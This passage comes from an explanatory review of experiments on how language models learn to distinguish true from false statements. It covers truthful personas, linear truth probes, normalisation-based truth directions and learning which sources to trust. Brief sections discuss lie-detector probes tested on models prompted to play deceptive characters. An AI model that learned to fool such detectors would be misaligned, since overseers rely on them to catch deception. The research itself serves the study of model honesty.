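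Joshi and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the activations at the equals sign. The probes had to predict whether the answer the model was about to give would be true, rather than judge a statement it had already read. They were trained on 5,000 equations from half of the operators and tested on 5,000 from the other half, so memorising which speaker is truthful on which operator would not help. The researchers repeated this with three random splits and used the layer with the best score. For every number of operators, the probes reached a higher F1 when the corpus contained a truthful group.

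This result is expected from the design, because only the speakers connect one operator to another. The true readings of two operators have nothing in common, since one may add 12 and another 55, and the constants in the false readings come from the same range. With a truthful group, a probe can learn from half of the operators that A and B give true answers, and this remains correct for the other half. Without a truthful group, a speaker's behaviour on ten operators does little to predict their behaviour on the next ten. A probe could still have some success, because at most one speaker is truthful on any operator. If the model represents a speaker as the odd one out, the probe could use that to detect truthfulness.

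The comparison therefore mostly shows that the activations contain the speaker's name or group. The scores also depend on how common true answers are. About half of the model's answers should be true with a truthful group, and at most about a quarter without one. If F1 is calculated for true answers, a probe that always predicts "true" scores 0.67 in the first case and at most 0.40 in the second.

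Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, encountered the same shortcut in much larger models. They collected false answers by instructing models to play characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers with an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could get every label right from the prompt alone. To prevent this, they also placed the true answers after the character's prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested did poorly on the false answers, especially in this version.

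### A familiar speaker and an unfamiliar operator

In the second test, Joshi and colleagues examined the model's own predictions for a combination of speaker and operator absent from its training data. This corpus has seven speakers, A to G, and four operators that work on digits. A, B and C use all four operators, while D, E, F and G use only the first three. D is untruthful on all three, G is truthful on all three, and E and F are in between.

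For example, one operator returns the first two digits of 2x in its true reading. In its false reading, it adds the last digit of x + y to the first two digits of y. For x = 47 and y = 36, the answers are 94 and 39. If this is the fourth operator, the model has learned from A, B and C how to compute both answers, but no equation has shown which one G would give.

In the table, T means a speaker is usually truthful on an operator, and U means they are usually untruthful. A question mark means the combination is missing from the training data. The last column shows one possible arrangement without a truthful group.

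| Speaker | Operators 1 to 4, with a truthful group | Operators 1 to 4, without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | T T T T | T T U U |
| B | T T T T | U U T T |
| C | U U U U | U T T U |
| D | U U U ? | U U U ? |
| G | T T T ? | T T T ? |

Joshi and colleagues measured the average probability the model gave the true answer on the fourth operator, in four runs with different assignments of the operators. With a truthful group, the model treated G as truthful and D as untruthful, with little variation between runs. Without a truthful group, the probability of the true answer was close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others.

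Answer frequency cannot explain the difference between D and G. In the corpus with a truthful group, the true answer is more common on the fourth operator, so a model that chose answers by frequency would favour it for every speaker. The trained model, however, favoured the false answer for D.

Both corpora contain many true answers for the fourth operator, but removing the group leaves the model no basis for connecting G with them. In the middle column, G's record matches those of A and B, and D's matches that of C, so the model can complete each row by copying a similar one. The last column has no such match. No training equation combines G with the fourth operator, so the loss never corrects the model's guess about G. An ideal learner, given that the reliabilities were unrelated, would divide its probability between the two answers. The trained models often settled on one answer, which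 varied from run to run.

The corpus without a group is also not a neutral comparison. A, B and C are each truthful on exactly two of the four operators, so a speaker who is truthful on the fourth matches G on only one of the other three, while a speaker who is untruthful on the fourth matches G on two. A model that copied the most similar speaker would therefore expect G to be untruthful on the fourth and, by the same reasoning, D to be truthful. A corpus with many speakers and a separate random draw for every combination would show more clearly what happens without a group.

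Predictions for E and F varied much more between runs than those for D and G, which suggests a limit even where the group exists. A speaker with a mixed record belongs to neither group, and the model has no stable way to extend that record to a new operator.

### Both answers are present whoever speaks

A model that uses the speaker's group could identify the group and compute only the answer that group would give, or it could compute both groups' answers and choose between them. Joshi and colleagues looked for both answers in the last layer of the model trained with a truthful group.

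They trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one, each on 50,000 examples. To keep the task simple, the probes predicted only the first digit at which the two answers differ. If the answers are 52 and 57, both probes read the activations at the 5, and one should produce a 2 and the other a 7. Control probes had to predict the answer of an unrelated operator, to show how much a probe could achieve without the model having computed the answer. These are the accuracies on the fourth operator:

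| What the probe predicts | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.66% | 91.88% | 97.84% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 47.82% | 45.36% | 45.29% | 46.33% |
| False answer | 96.38% | 94.73% | 90.78% | 79.33% |
| Control for the false answer | 24.58% | 25.03% | 24.98% | 23.91% |

For D, who always favoured the false readings in training, the probe still found the true answer 92.66 per cent of the time. Joshi and colleagues, who describe these experiments as preliminary, conclude that the model computes and stores both answers and then outputs one according to the persona. They add that this could help explain why fine-tuning makes models more truthful so readily, since it would only need to change which answer the model outputs.

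The controls score well above the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten digits. One probable reason is that some digits are much more common than others, since more than half of the whole numbers up to 200 begin with 1. Even so, the probes beat their controls by at least 44 percentage points. The false answer is harder to read when G is speaking than when D is. At the last layer, the model seems to have begun to favour one answer without discarding the other.

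Computing both the true and the false answer also lowers the model's loss on this corpus, because every speaker occasionally departs from their usual reading. For a speaker with a reliability of 0.9, the best prediction gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and the false one 0.1. A model that computed only the true answer would have to spread that 0.1 over the nine other digits, which would raise its average loss by about 0.22 at the digit where the two answers differ. If speakers never departed from their usual reading, computing the other one might help less.

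Mallen and colleagues found a similar result in much larger models, which give wrong answers when the prompt names Bob but not when it names Alice. They trained probes on the correct answers to test whether the last layer still encoded them. On hard questions, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when the prompt named Bob and 0.867 when it named Alice. However, these models had learned a lot from ordinary text before Bob appeared in their training, so the information the probes detected need not come from a group of truthful speakers.

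### What the arithmetic corpus leaves out

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that naming each speaker with a token is one of their simplifications, but an experiment by Andreas suggests that a model can do without names when each text is consistent. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe the propositions in set A, some believe those in a different set B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a recurrent neural network on 10,000 unsigned articles of ten propositions each.

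A linear classifier identified the kind of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy, which is about as good as possible. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of starting with five propositions from the same set. An ideal reader would mistake only those articles for the work of a more consistent author and would be right 97.9 per cent of the time.

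Andreas could also steer the network. When it started from the average activations for articles by the first kind of author, it produced propositions from A 89 per cent of the time. The network had thus learned to recognise and imitate unnamed authors, but nothing in the encyclopedia made A truer than B. The network also did not have to recognise a group of similar authors across different topics, an ability the persona hypothesis requires.

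Another simplification is that the true and false readings are equally difficult. This helps to isolate the effect of the speakers, because the true reading has no advantage from being simpler. In real text, one reading may be too hard for a model, which then cannot compute both answers and choose between them, even if it correctly identifies the speaker.

Unlike real experts, the truthful speakers also agree with each other on nearly everything. The arithmetic experiments compare speakers who are truthful everywhere with speakers who are truthful in areas that barely overlap, and most real sources probably fall somewhere between. The unstable predictions for E and F give some reason to doubt that a persona would extend neatly to such sources. It remains unclear how much overlap a truthful group needs.

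### Membership of a group or truth

All three tests are compatible with the view that the model has learned which speakers belong together and nothing about truth. If the true statements in the seven-speaker corpus were false and the false ones true, A, B and G would be the untruthful speakers. A researcher would then report that dishonesty carries over to new operators, based on the same predictions that Joshi and colleagues report as honesty carrying over.

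The probes that predict whether an answer will be true do not show that the model represents answers as true or false, because the researcher supplies the labels. If the labels were swapped, the same probes would learn the opposite direction. The presence of both answers in the activations does not show this either, since the model could compute 94 and 39 without representing one as true and the other as false.

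This objection limits what the arithmetic experiment can establish, but it does not refute the persona hypothesis, which holds that models come to distinguish truth by grouping speakers. Joshi and colleagues claim only to have shown that features exist by which a model can group truthful speakers. In the experiment, the true readings of the operators share no other property, so the model can recognise a true answer to a new operator only from the group its speaker belongs to. The design therefore comes close to assuming that models need a truthful group. The experiment shows that such a group can be enough, but not whether models need one when true statements have more in common.

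Truths in mathematics have more in common than falsehoods do, and the slight preference for correct solutions that Krestnikov found appeared without any speakers to group. The preference disappeared when errors followed a consistent false rule, except when the rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Consistent liars in the arithmetic corpus resemble consistent false rules, since their answers are as orderly as the truth.

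Joshi and colleagues also count other kinds of shared features as part of a persona, such as forum comments that mark a statement as false, which a model could use to group true and false statements. This definition covers almost any regularity that correlates with truth. The hypothesis becomes easier to test once a researcher specifies the feature and removes it from the corpus, as the arithmetic experiment did with the pattern of agreement among speakers.

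Recent work on larger models finds that truthful and untruthful personas form separate groups, but also that persona and truth are partly distinct. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instructed Llama-3.2-3B to answer as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the direction along which these averages varied most. This direction, found without labels, cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the default assistant lay close to the honest group.

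Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to answer as historical figures. The model then identified itself as the right person 98.4 per cent of the time. On a truth probe's scale, the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The score rose by only 0.05 for false claims that the figure would have believed. If the probe had tracked only what the current persona believes, the scores for these claims should have risen close to 1.

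## How a truth direction forms in a small transformer

Unlike the arithmetic corpus, Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus has no named speakers, so a model can recognise an unreliable text only by comparing it with facts it has already learned. They worked out how a one-layer transformer can do this, in enough detail that a reader can follow the numbers by hand.

In each example x y x′ y′, the attributes y and y′ are both correct with probability ρ and both random otherwise. "Avelin Pell Cordel Rusk" is a true example and "Avelin Quint Cordel Pell" is a false one. The design assumes what Ravfogel and colleagues call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A corpus of news articles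 gives the hypothesis some support. The hypothesis reduces the persona idea to a single number, ρ.

### The gain from tracking truth

Let T be the hidden bit that records whether an example is true, and let A be the number of possible attributes. Suppose a model has memorised every fact but ignores the first pair when it predicts y′. Its best prediction is

P(correct attribute) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / A
P(each wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ) / A

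When A is large, the average loss of this prediction, in bits, is close to

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂((1 − ρ) / A) = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A

where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy, the average number of bits needed to record T. A model that knows T loses nothing on true examples and log₂ A bits on false ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) log₂ A. Tracking T therefore saves H(ρ) bits per example.

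| ρ | Gain from tracking T, in bits | Loss that remains with 512 attributes, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

These gains are the limits as the number of attributes grows. With 512 attributes, they are at most about 1 per cent smaller. The model is never given T, but it can infer T almost perfectly from the first pair.

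At ρ = 0.99, more than four fifths of the gain comes from the rare false examples. When y′ is random, a model that ignores the first pair has a loss of about 15.6 bits, while a model that predicts a random attribute has a loss of only 9. Using the first pair therefore lowers the loss by 6.6 bits on one example in a hundred and by 0.014 bits on each of the others. This may partly explain why trained models take so long to start tracking truth.

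### How a match cancels

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a transformer simple enough to inspect directly. In its activations, each token has one slot that marks it as input and another that scores it as the next token. Here e[x] denotes a 1 in the slot that marks x as input, u[y] a 1 in the slot that scores y, and p₃ a 1 in the slot that marks the third position. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, averages over all the tokens read so far. The value matrix W, the only part of the model that training changes, determines what each token contributes to that average.

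At the second subject, where the model has to predict y′, the activations are

v = e[x′] + p₃ + ⅓ (W e[x] + W e[y] + W e[x′])

This omits W's contributions from the positions, which are the same for every example. Layer normalisation then divides v by its length ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The model computes its scores from the normalised vector and turns them into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher scores exponentially more weight.

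After training, W has a regular structure. If g(x) is the correct attribute of x and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs, then

W e[x] = −α₁ e[x] + β₁ u[g(x)]
W e[y] = α₂ e[g⁻¹(y)] − β₂ u[y]

with four positive coefficients. The term β₁ u[g(x)] is the stored fact, since reading "Avelin" raises the score of "Pell". An attribute does the reverse. "Pell" adds back the trace of "Avelin" and lowers its own score. Together, the first subject and the first attribute contribute

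ζ(x, y) = −α₁ e[x] + α₂ e[g⁻¹(y)] + β₁ u[g(x)] − β₂ u[y]

If y is the correct attribute, the two e terms fall in the same slot and so do the two u terms. The terms in each pair have opposite signs, so they cancel at least partly, and completely if α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂. If y is wrong, the four terms fall in four different slots and nothing cancels. The squared length of ζ is therefore smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ for a true pair than for a false one.

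The four invented countries show what follows from this. Set all four coefficients to 3, which makes every entry a whole number, and let the second subject be Cordel, whose capital is Rusk:

| | After "Avelin Pell" (true) | After "Avelin Quint" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| What the first pair leaves in v | Nothing | −1 for reading Avelin, +1 for reading Borsa, +1 for scoring Pell, −1 for scoring Quint |
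| What the rest of the model puts in v | +1 for the position, +1 for scoring Rusk | +1 for the position, +1 for scoring Rusk |
| Length of v | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| Position entry after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score of Rusk after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Score of Pell after normalisation | 0 | 0.41 |
| Probability of Rusk | 76% | 35% |
| Probability of Pell | 3% | 35% |
| Probability of Quint | 3% | 1% |

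For the probabilities, the scores are multiplied by the square root of the number of slots, here √19, as in the original model.

Before normalisation, the entry for Rusk is 1 in both columns. In the true example, the vector otherwise contains only the position, so the entry for Rusk keeps a large part of the fixed total length. In the false example, four leftover entries also take up length, so the score of Rusk shrinks. The model therefore becomes more confident after a true pair, even though no component computes whether the pair was true.

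Theorem 1 states this for any W of the form above. After a true pair, the correct second attribute leads every other token by at least min(β₁, β₂) / (3‖v‖). After a false pair, its lead is zero because it ties with the correct attribute of the first subject. This tie is a flaw, since the second attribute is random after "Avelin Quint" and an ideal predictor would give each of the four capitals 25 per cent. The mechanism rightly lowers the probability of Rusk, but it also raises that of Pell, which is no more likely than the others.

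### Why normalisation makes truth linear

Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true from false pairs at the first attribute (Theorem 2). Four pairs are enough to prove this. "Avelin Pell" and "Borsa Quint" are true, while "Avelin Quint" and "Borsa Pell" are false. Without normalisation, the probe's score for a pair is one number for the subject plus one number for the attribute. The two true pairs contain the same four tokens as the two false pairs, so their scores have the same total. A probe that separated them would score both true pairs above some threshold and both false pairs below it, which would give the true pairs a higher total.

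Normalisation removes the obstacle because it divides by a length that depends on whether subject and attribute match. The position entry is 1 in every example before normalisation and 1/‖v‖ afterwards. In the table above, it becomes 0.71 for the true example and 0.41 for the false one, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The second half of Theorem 2 shows that a separating direction always exists once the model normalises, provided that α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ is not zero. If the coefficients are equal, the distance from the threshold to the nearest example grows with their size, towards a limit of about 0.35.

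In this model, the truth direction is just the slot for the position, and it measures how much of the first pair failed to cancel. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that a linear encoding of truth can arise without any built-in semantics, and the example supports this conclusion.

### Cancellation as noise removal

Theorem 3 shows how training produces the structure of W in a simplified model without positions, assuming that W starts at zero and the training steps are very large. Two steps on predicting y from x, followed by one on predicting y′, produce the structure, apart from errors that become negligible when there are many subjects.

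The first step stores the facts, so that x raises the score of g(x). In the second step, normalisation starts to matter. The gradient increases the share of the vector that goes to g(x) by increasing the entry for g(x) and shrinking the entry for x. Shrinking the entry for x produces the term −α₁ e[x].

The third step produces the cancellation. When the model predicts the capital of Cordel, the stored fact about Avelin interferes by raising the score of Pell and lengthening the vector. In a true example, "Pell" always follows "Avelin", so training can remove the interference by making "Pell" subtract what "Avelin" contributed.

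False examples play almost no part in this proof because their attributes are random, so their effects on W average out. By this account, the model learns to clear away a completed true statement, and a false statement stands out because the model fails to clear it away. The structure should then appear even at ρ = 1, when the corpus has no false examples and the entropy gain is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the simple model on such a corpus and found that it still separated true pairs from false ones. The entropy gain is therefore not why the truth direction forms in this model, though it does show why tracking truth would be useful.

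In a run with 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, the parts of W appeared in nearly the same order as in the proof. The stored facts came first, then the terms by which each subject and each attribute subtracts itself, and finally the link from an attribute back to its subject.

### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of the model, including the attention and the vectors that represent the tokens. These models still had no feedforward layers, the parts of an ordinary transformer that process each position separately. The main setting had one layer, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, and they averaged the results over five runs. During training, they repeatedly fitted linear probes to tell true from false examples, always on a balanced set.

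Within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the models had memorised the facts. They gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 whether the first pair was true or false, and the probes could not yet separate true pairs from false ones. The probes abruptly became able to do so after about 7,500 batches. By then the models had been trained on roughly a million examples, of which only about 10,000 were false. At around the same time, the probability of the correct attribute after a false pair began to fall. The timing suggests that the models use the truth direction, but does not prove it, since nobody intervened on the direction in these small models.

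In the trained models, as in the simple one, attention at the second subject roughly averages the first subject and its attribute, and probes do no better than guessing before normalisation but succeed after it. However, much of the cancellation happens at a different step. A subject and its correct attribute have approximately opposite values along the main axis on which the token vectors vary, so they partly cancel as soon as the model averages them.

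When Ravfogel and colleagues froze random token vectors and trained everything else on 32 subjects, the pattern in the attention weights looked much like the original W. When they trained the token vectors too, the pattern partly disappeared and varied more between runs. Theorems 1 and 2 assume a particular arrangement, so they apply to these models only by analogy.

Changes to the corpus and the model had the following effects:

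| What changed | Effect on the truth direction |
|---|---|
| ρ raised towards 1 | It forms later, but still forms at 0.999 |
| ρ set to exactly 1 | It does not form if the model can learn its attention |
| More subjects, or a different width | It persists at the second subject, except at a width of 32 |
| Three layers instead of one | In four of five runs it forms at the first attribute, and the second subject copies it in the next layer |

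A higher ρ lowers the entropy gain, so the delay is consistent with the gain driving the process. But a higher ρ also makes false examples rarer, which could explain the delay too, and Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the timing. The position where truth is readable depends on the model's attention. In the simple model, attention always includes everything read so far, so truth is readable at both the first attribute and the second subject. A one-layer model that learns its attention needs the information only at the second subject, and true and false examples are much less separated at the first attribute. A researcher who probed only the end of the first statement could miss most of the signal.

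### The disagreement at ρ = 1

If every example is true, the simple model forms a truth direction and the fully trained one does not, because their attention differs. A model can cancel interference from the first pair with the value matrix, or avoid it by not attending to that pair. The simple model can only cancel it. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a model that can do either quickly learns to attend only to the current token. It then predicts true examples well but lacks the information to recognise a false one.

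They support this with a calculation in which the first gradient step on the attention weights moves attention towards the second subject. The calculation assumes that W already has its final structure and that the model still divides its probability between the attributes of both subjects. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because a W with that structure cancels the first subject's attribute in every true example, leaving little interference to avoid. The argument works better for a model that hasn't yet learned to cancel that attribute.

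At ρ = 0.99, true examples make up 99 per cent of the corpus and should pull attention away from the first pair in the same way, yet the truth direction forms. Ravfogel and colleagues concede that their calculation does not explain this. The natural guess is that the entropy gain is responsible, since a model that stops attending to the first pair loses 0.08 bits per example. If so, false examples matter in trained models mainly because they make the first pair useful to attend to. The theorems do not cover this explanation.

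### What "true" means here

The mechanism compares an attribute with the one the model has stored, which is the one that appears most often in training. In this corpus, that is also the true attribute. This holds even at ρ = 0.1, where nine examples in ten are random but the correct attribute is still about 58 times as common as any particular wrong one. If most texts gave Quint as the capital of Avelin, the same mechanism would store Quint, and "Avelin Pell" would be the pair that fails to cancel.

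The corpus also has only one relation, so each subject has a single attribute and W can store the fact under the subject alone. If the corpus gave both the capital and the currency of Avelin, the model would have to combine subject and relation before it could look up either one. Since the truth direction measures only what is left over, it could in principle serve every relation at once. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this, and when they repeated the experiment with English sentences, they again trained on one relation at a time. In large models, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports both truth directions that work only in some domains and more general ones.

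Two further simplifications help the mechanism. In each example, the two attributes are either both correct or both random, whereas a real author who gets one fact wrong may get the next one right. The false attributes are spread evenly over all 512 possibilities, whereas people who get a capital wrong usually name another well-known city. Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably not the only way a truth direction can arise. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model trained on web text, they found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation.

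### A liar who follows a rule

Suppose the false examples came from Dora, who names the next country's capital. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both follow Dora's rule. On the second attribute, a model that has learned both rules but does not track T has an average loss of H(ρ), and one that tracks T has a loss of zero. Tracking T therefore reduces the loss by H(ρ), the same amount as with random errors. At ρ = 0.99, this is the whole loss on the second attribute, compared with about half of it when errors are random.

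The cancellation would still detect Dora's errors as long as she is rare. She would write "Avelin Quint", the false pair in the worked example, but the model would then predict her next answer badly. Dora gives Stow as the capital of Cordel, so the best prediction after "Avelin Quint" is Stow with near certainty. The model in the example gives Stow about 6 per cent and still favours Rusk and Pell. It has become less confident in the truth, which is the right response to random errors but not to Dora's predictable ones.

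No choice of W can correct this while the attention stays fixed. The first pair changes the capitals' scores by the same amounts whatever the second subject is, and normalisation then divides all the scores by one positive number, which doesn't change their order. To imitate both rules, the model would have to score each country's true capital above Dora's answer after a true pair, and below it after one of her pairs. If we subtract the score of Dora's answer from that of the true capital, before normalisation, and add up the differences over all four countries, the total would have to be positive after a true pair and negative after one of Dora's. But each capital is the true answer for one country and Dora's answer for another, so the first pair's contributions cancel and the total is the same in both cases.

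A model therefore needs some part that combines "this speaker follows Dora's rule" with "the question is about Cordel". The feedforward layers of an ordinary transformer can do this. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a circuit of this kind in two-layer models. They trained the models on sequences that each follow one Markov chain from a fixed set. A Markov chain is a table that gives the probability of each next state for every current state. Each chain resembles a speaker with a fixed rule, although the corpus has nothing to do with truth.

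When the set of chains was small enough, the models learned to identify the chain from the sequence and retrieve its table from memory. The first layer encodes each state together with the one before it. Attention in the second layer pools these encodings across the sequence into a summary of which chain is in use, and the last feedforward layer uses that summary to predict what follows the current state. Gibson and colleagues report that the circuit needs the attention and feedforward parts of both layers. Averaging and normalisation are enough to handle random errors, but they do not produce this circuit on their own.

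Such a model might still have something that looks like a truth direction. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes models whose activations carry a weight for each rule they have memorised, equal to the posterior probability that this rule produced the sequence. It proves that, under certain conditions on the activations, two more transformer blocks can turn these weights into nearly the best possible prediction. With Anna's rule and Dora's, the prediction would be

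P(y′) = r × P(y′ | Anna's rule) + (1 − r) × P(y′ | Dora's rule)

where r is the probability that Anna's rule is in force. A probe that could read r would separate true from false examples perfectly. But r says which rule applies, and nothing in the formula makes Anna's rule the true one.

The length of the activations would also fail to distinguish true statements from false ones if both rules were equally common. A model that stored Pell and Quint as equally good answers for Avelin would be left with half a unit too much of one and half a unit too little of the other, and the remainder would have the same length whichever answer it read. The difference in length that separates truth from random error would therefore shrink as Dora's share of the corpus approached one half. If the model stored whichever answer was more common, the difference would reverse once Dora's share passed one half,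 and the true statements would be the ones that fail to cancel.

These predictions extend the equations of Ravfogel and colleagues, whose experiments contain no such liar. Krestnikov trained models on consistent false rules but measured only their output, not their activations. The missing experiment would need a generator with Dora's rule, a small transformer with feedforward layers, and probes fitted at several values of ρ. It would take little compute, since Ravfogel and colleagues' models each took at most half an hour to train.

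## Learning which sources to trust

Ravfogel and colleagues' models can detect an unreliable text because it contradicts facts they have memorised. This doesn't work for a claim about something no other document mentions. Suppose only one document in a corpus gives the currency of Avelin, and Dora wrote it. The only clue to whether she is right is her record on other subjects. To use it, a model must learn from separate documents how often Dora agrees with the rest of the corpus, and then change its answers less in response to her new claims than to Anna's.

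In the arithmetic experiments, the model also applied a speaker's record to new questions, but it only had to predict what a named speaker would write. Here the test question is about the currency of Avelin and doesn't name anyone.

### One tag that is always right and one that is always wrong

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using their aliases for famous people. In a definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the random tag "qwerty" represents the source. Separate documents contain questions and answers about xyz. The six questions about each person cover gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Most dates are given only to the nearest decade or century, because an exact birthday would identify the person almost as surely as a definition.

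One tag, here called R, marks reliable definitions, and the other, U, marks unreliable ones. In the first stage of training, the answers about an alias always fit the person named if the definition is tagged R, and never fit if it is tagged U. For example, if a U definition says that "abc" is Socrates, the answers might place abc in the United Kingdom. The second stage contains only definitions, all for new people and new aliases, and introduces a third tag, N.

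| Stage | Definition | Questions in training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, always fits the answers | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | U, never fits the answers | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | None | Yes, with an alias | 400 |
| 1 | None | Yes, with the real name | 400 |
| 2 | R | No | 320 |
| 2 | U | No | 320 |
| 2 | N, a new tag | No | 320 |

The model made 20 passes through the first stage and 10 through the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it all six questions about each new alias. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different aliases, tags and divisions of the people. On average, the model answered more accurately about aliases with R definitions than about those with U definitions. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant.

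They call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it usually requires a special algorithm. Here, ordinary next-token training in the first stage changed how much the model learned from new documents in the second, even though the second stage contained no questions that could have rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

Within each stage, the model's training loss was practically the same on R and U definitions, so it had not simply memorised R definitions better. It could complete both kinds equally well, but it made less use of U definitions when answering questions. It didn't ignore U definitions altogether. On first-stage questions held out from training, they did slight harm compared with having no definition, while R definitions helped.

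Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. Accuracy was lower on this test, but the gap between R and U was larger. The model did best on aliases defined under N, the tag it had never seen before, even though R had always been reliable. They say they cannot explain this result. When they trained the model on both stages' documents together, it did better on R than on N.

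The two-stage result is therefore better evidence that the model discounts U than that it gives R extra credit. My best guess is that repetition causes this, since 20 passes over the same 1,000 names may tie R to those names and make it harder to attach new ones.

 

The gap between the tags also depends on how consistent they are. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied α, the share of R definitions that fit the answers, which was also the share of U definitions that did not. At α = 0.5, the tags carry no information, and the model distinguished definitions only by whether they fit the answers. The gap between R and U grew as α rose. At α = 0.95, the model adopted R's false definitions more than U's true ones, even though five training questions contradicted each of those R definitions and five supported each of those U definitions. The source's record therefore outweighed direct evidence about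 the alias.

### Model size and training from scratch

The effect first becomes noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion parameters, and it grows with model size. This may be because larger models have learned more facts, rather than because they are better at weighing sources. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that the answers about "abc" don't fit him. On a harder set of questions about films, books and other works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed the effect.

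Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a number game, so that it had no earlier knowledge to draw on. Each of 8,000 aliases stands for a whole number from 0 to 99, and a question asks whether that number is in a list of eight. Over 50 runs, the model again learned more from new definitions under the reliable tag. The effect was weak but statistically very clear. It also appeared in an image classifier, where the tag was a pattern of pixels.

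The number game also shows when sources don't help a model. Each alias had twelve training questions, six with the answer "yes". If the other numbers in each list are random, three such lists are usually enough to identify the number, so an ideal learner would hardly need the definition. The small model still benefited from it. But when the researchers added more questions per alias, its accuracy on new questions rose to as much as 99 per cent and the definitions stopped making a difference.

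### Two possible mechanisms

One explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition, g_q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias, and η the size of the training step. After one small step on the definition,

change in the loss on the question ≈ −η (g_d · g_q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment after the first stage, using second-stage definitions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were more closely aligned for R than for U.

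By the formula, a definition helps with a question when their gradients are aligned, so this nearly restates the result. It doesn't explain why the first stage aligns them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training on small batches favours weights at which different batches have similar gradients. This tendency should weaken as batches grow, and the effect did weaken, nearly disappearing when each step used almost the whole dataset. But accuracy also fell in all conditions, so they do not consider the test conclusive.

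The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store R and U definitions in slightly different places in its weights and learn to retrieve mainly from the R location when it answers questions. New R definitions would then end up in the location the model already uses.

If the model worked out an alias's tag when answering a question, a probe should be able to read the tag from the model's activations on that question. Linear probes did no better than chance when definitions followed the usual order of tag, alias and name. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag, probably because the model then has to predict the tag from the alias. The difference in learning appears with both orders, so a source's reliability can affect what a model learns even if a linear probe cannot detect that reliability when the model uses the fact.

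Models retain some information about how they learned a fact. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, reports that linear probes were about 90 per cent accurate at detecting whether a model had learned a fact early or late in training. Developers can also train models to retain this kind of information. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model on two versions of each example, one of which requires the model to name the dataset the example came from.

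A third account describes the behaviour more than the mechanism. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, interpret implicit meta-learning as inference to the best explanation: the model infers a source's reliability because it would explain the pattern in the training data. Their experiments suggest that such inferences are fragile. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots and then showed it sample replies. The model could name the chatbot that always answers in German but struggled with the other two.

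The task is easier when the evidence is in the prompt. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues placed each definition directly before its question, the model learned to use R definitions and ignore U ones, including for new aliases. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) also puts the accuracy records of fictional informants in the prompt. The model can then compare a source with its record while reading, without any change to its weights.

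### Two news outlets that disagree

In Krasheninnikov's corpus, each alias has only one definition. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) instead uses two sources that contradict each other. Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, give different descriptions of the task each of 60 invented chatbots performs. For 40 of the chatbots, the corpus also contains descriptions with no source, which match one of the two outlets. TechNews's reliability is the share of these descriptions that match its own, and BusinessNews's reliability is the remaining share.

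Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which the corpus offers only the two conflicting reports. They repeated the fine-tuning five times for each level of reliability:

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
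| 50% | 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75 per cent of the time, the model followed it more often than that. This is sensible because nothing indicates which of the 20 reports are wrong, so the best guess each time is to follow the more reliable outlet.

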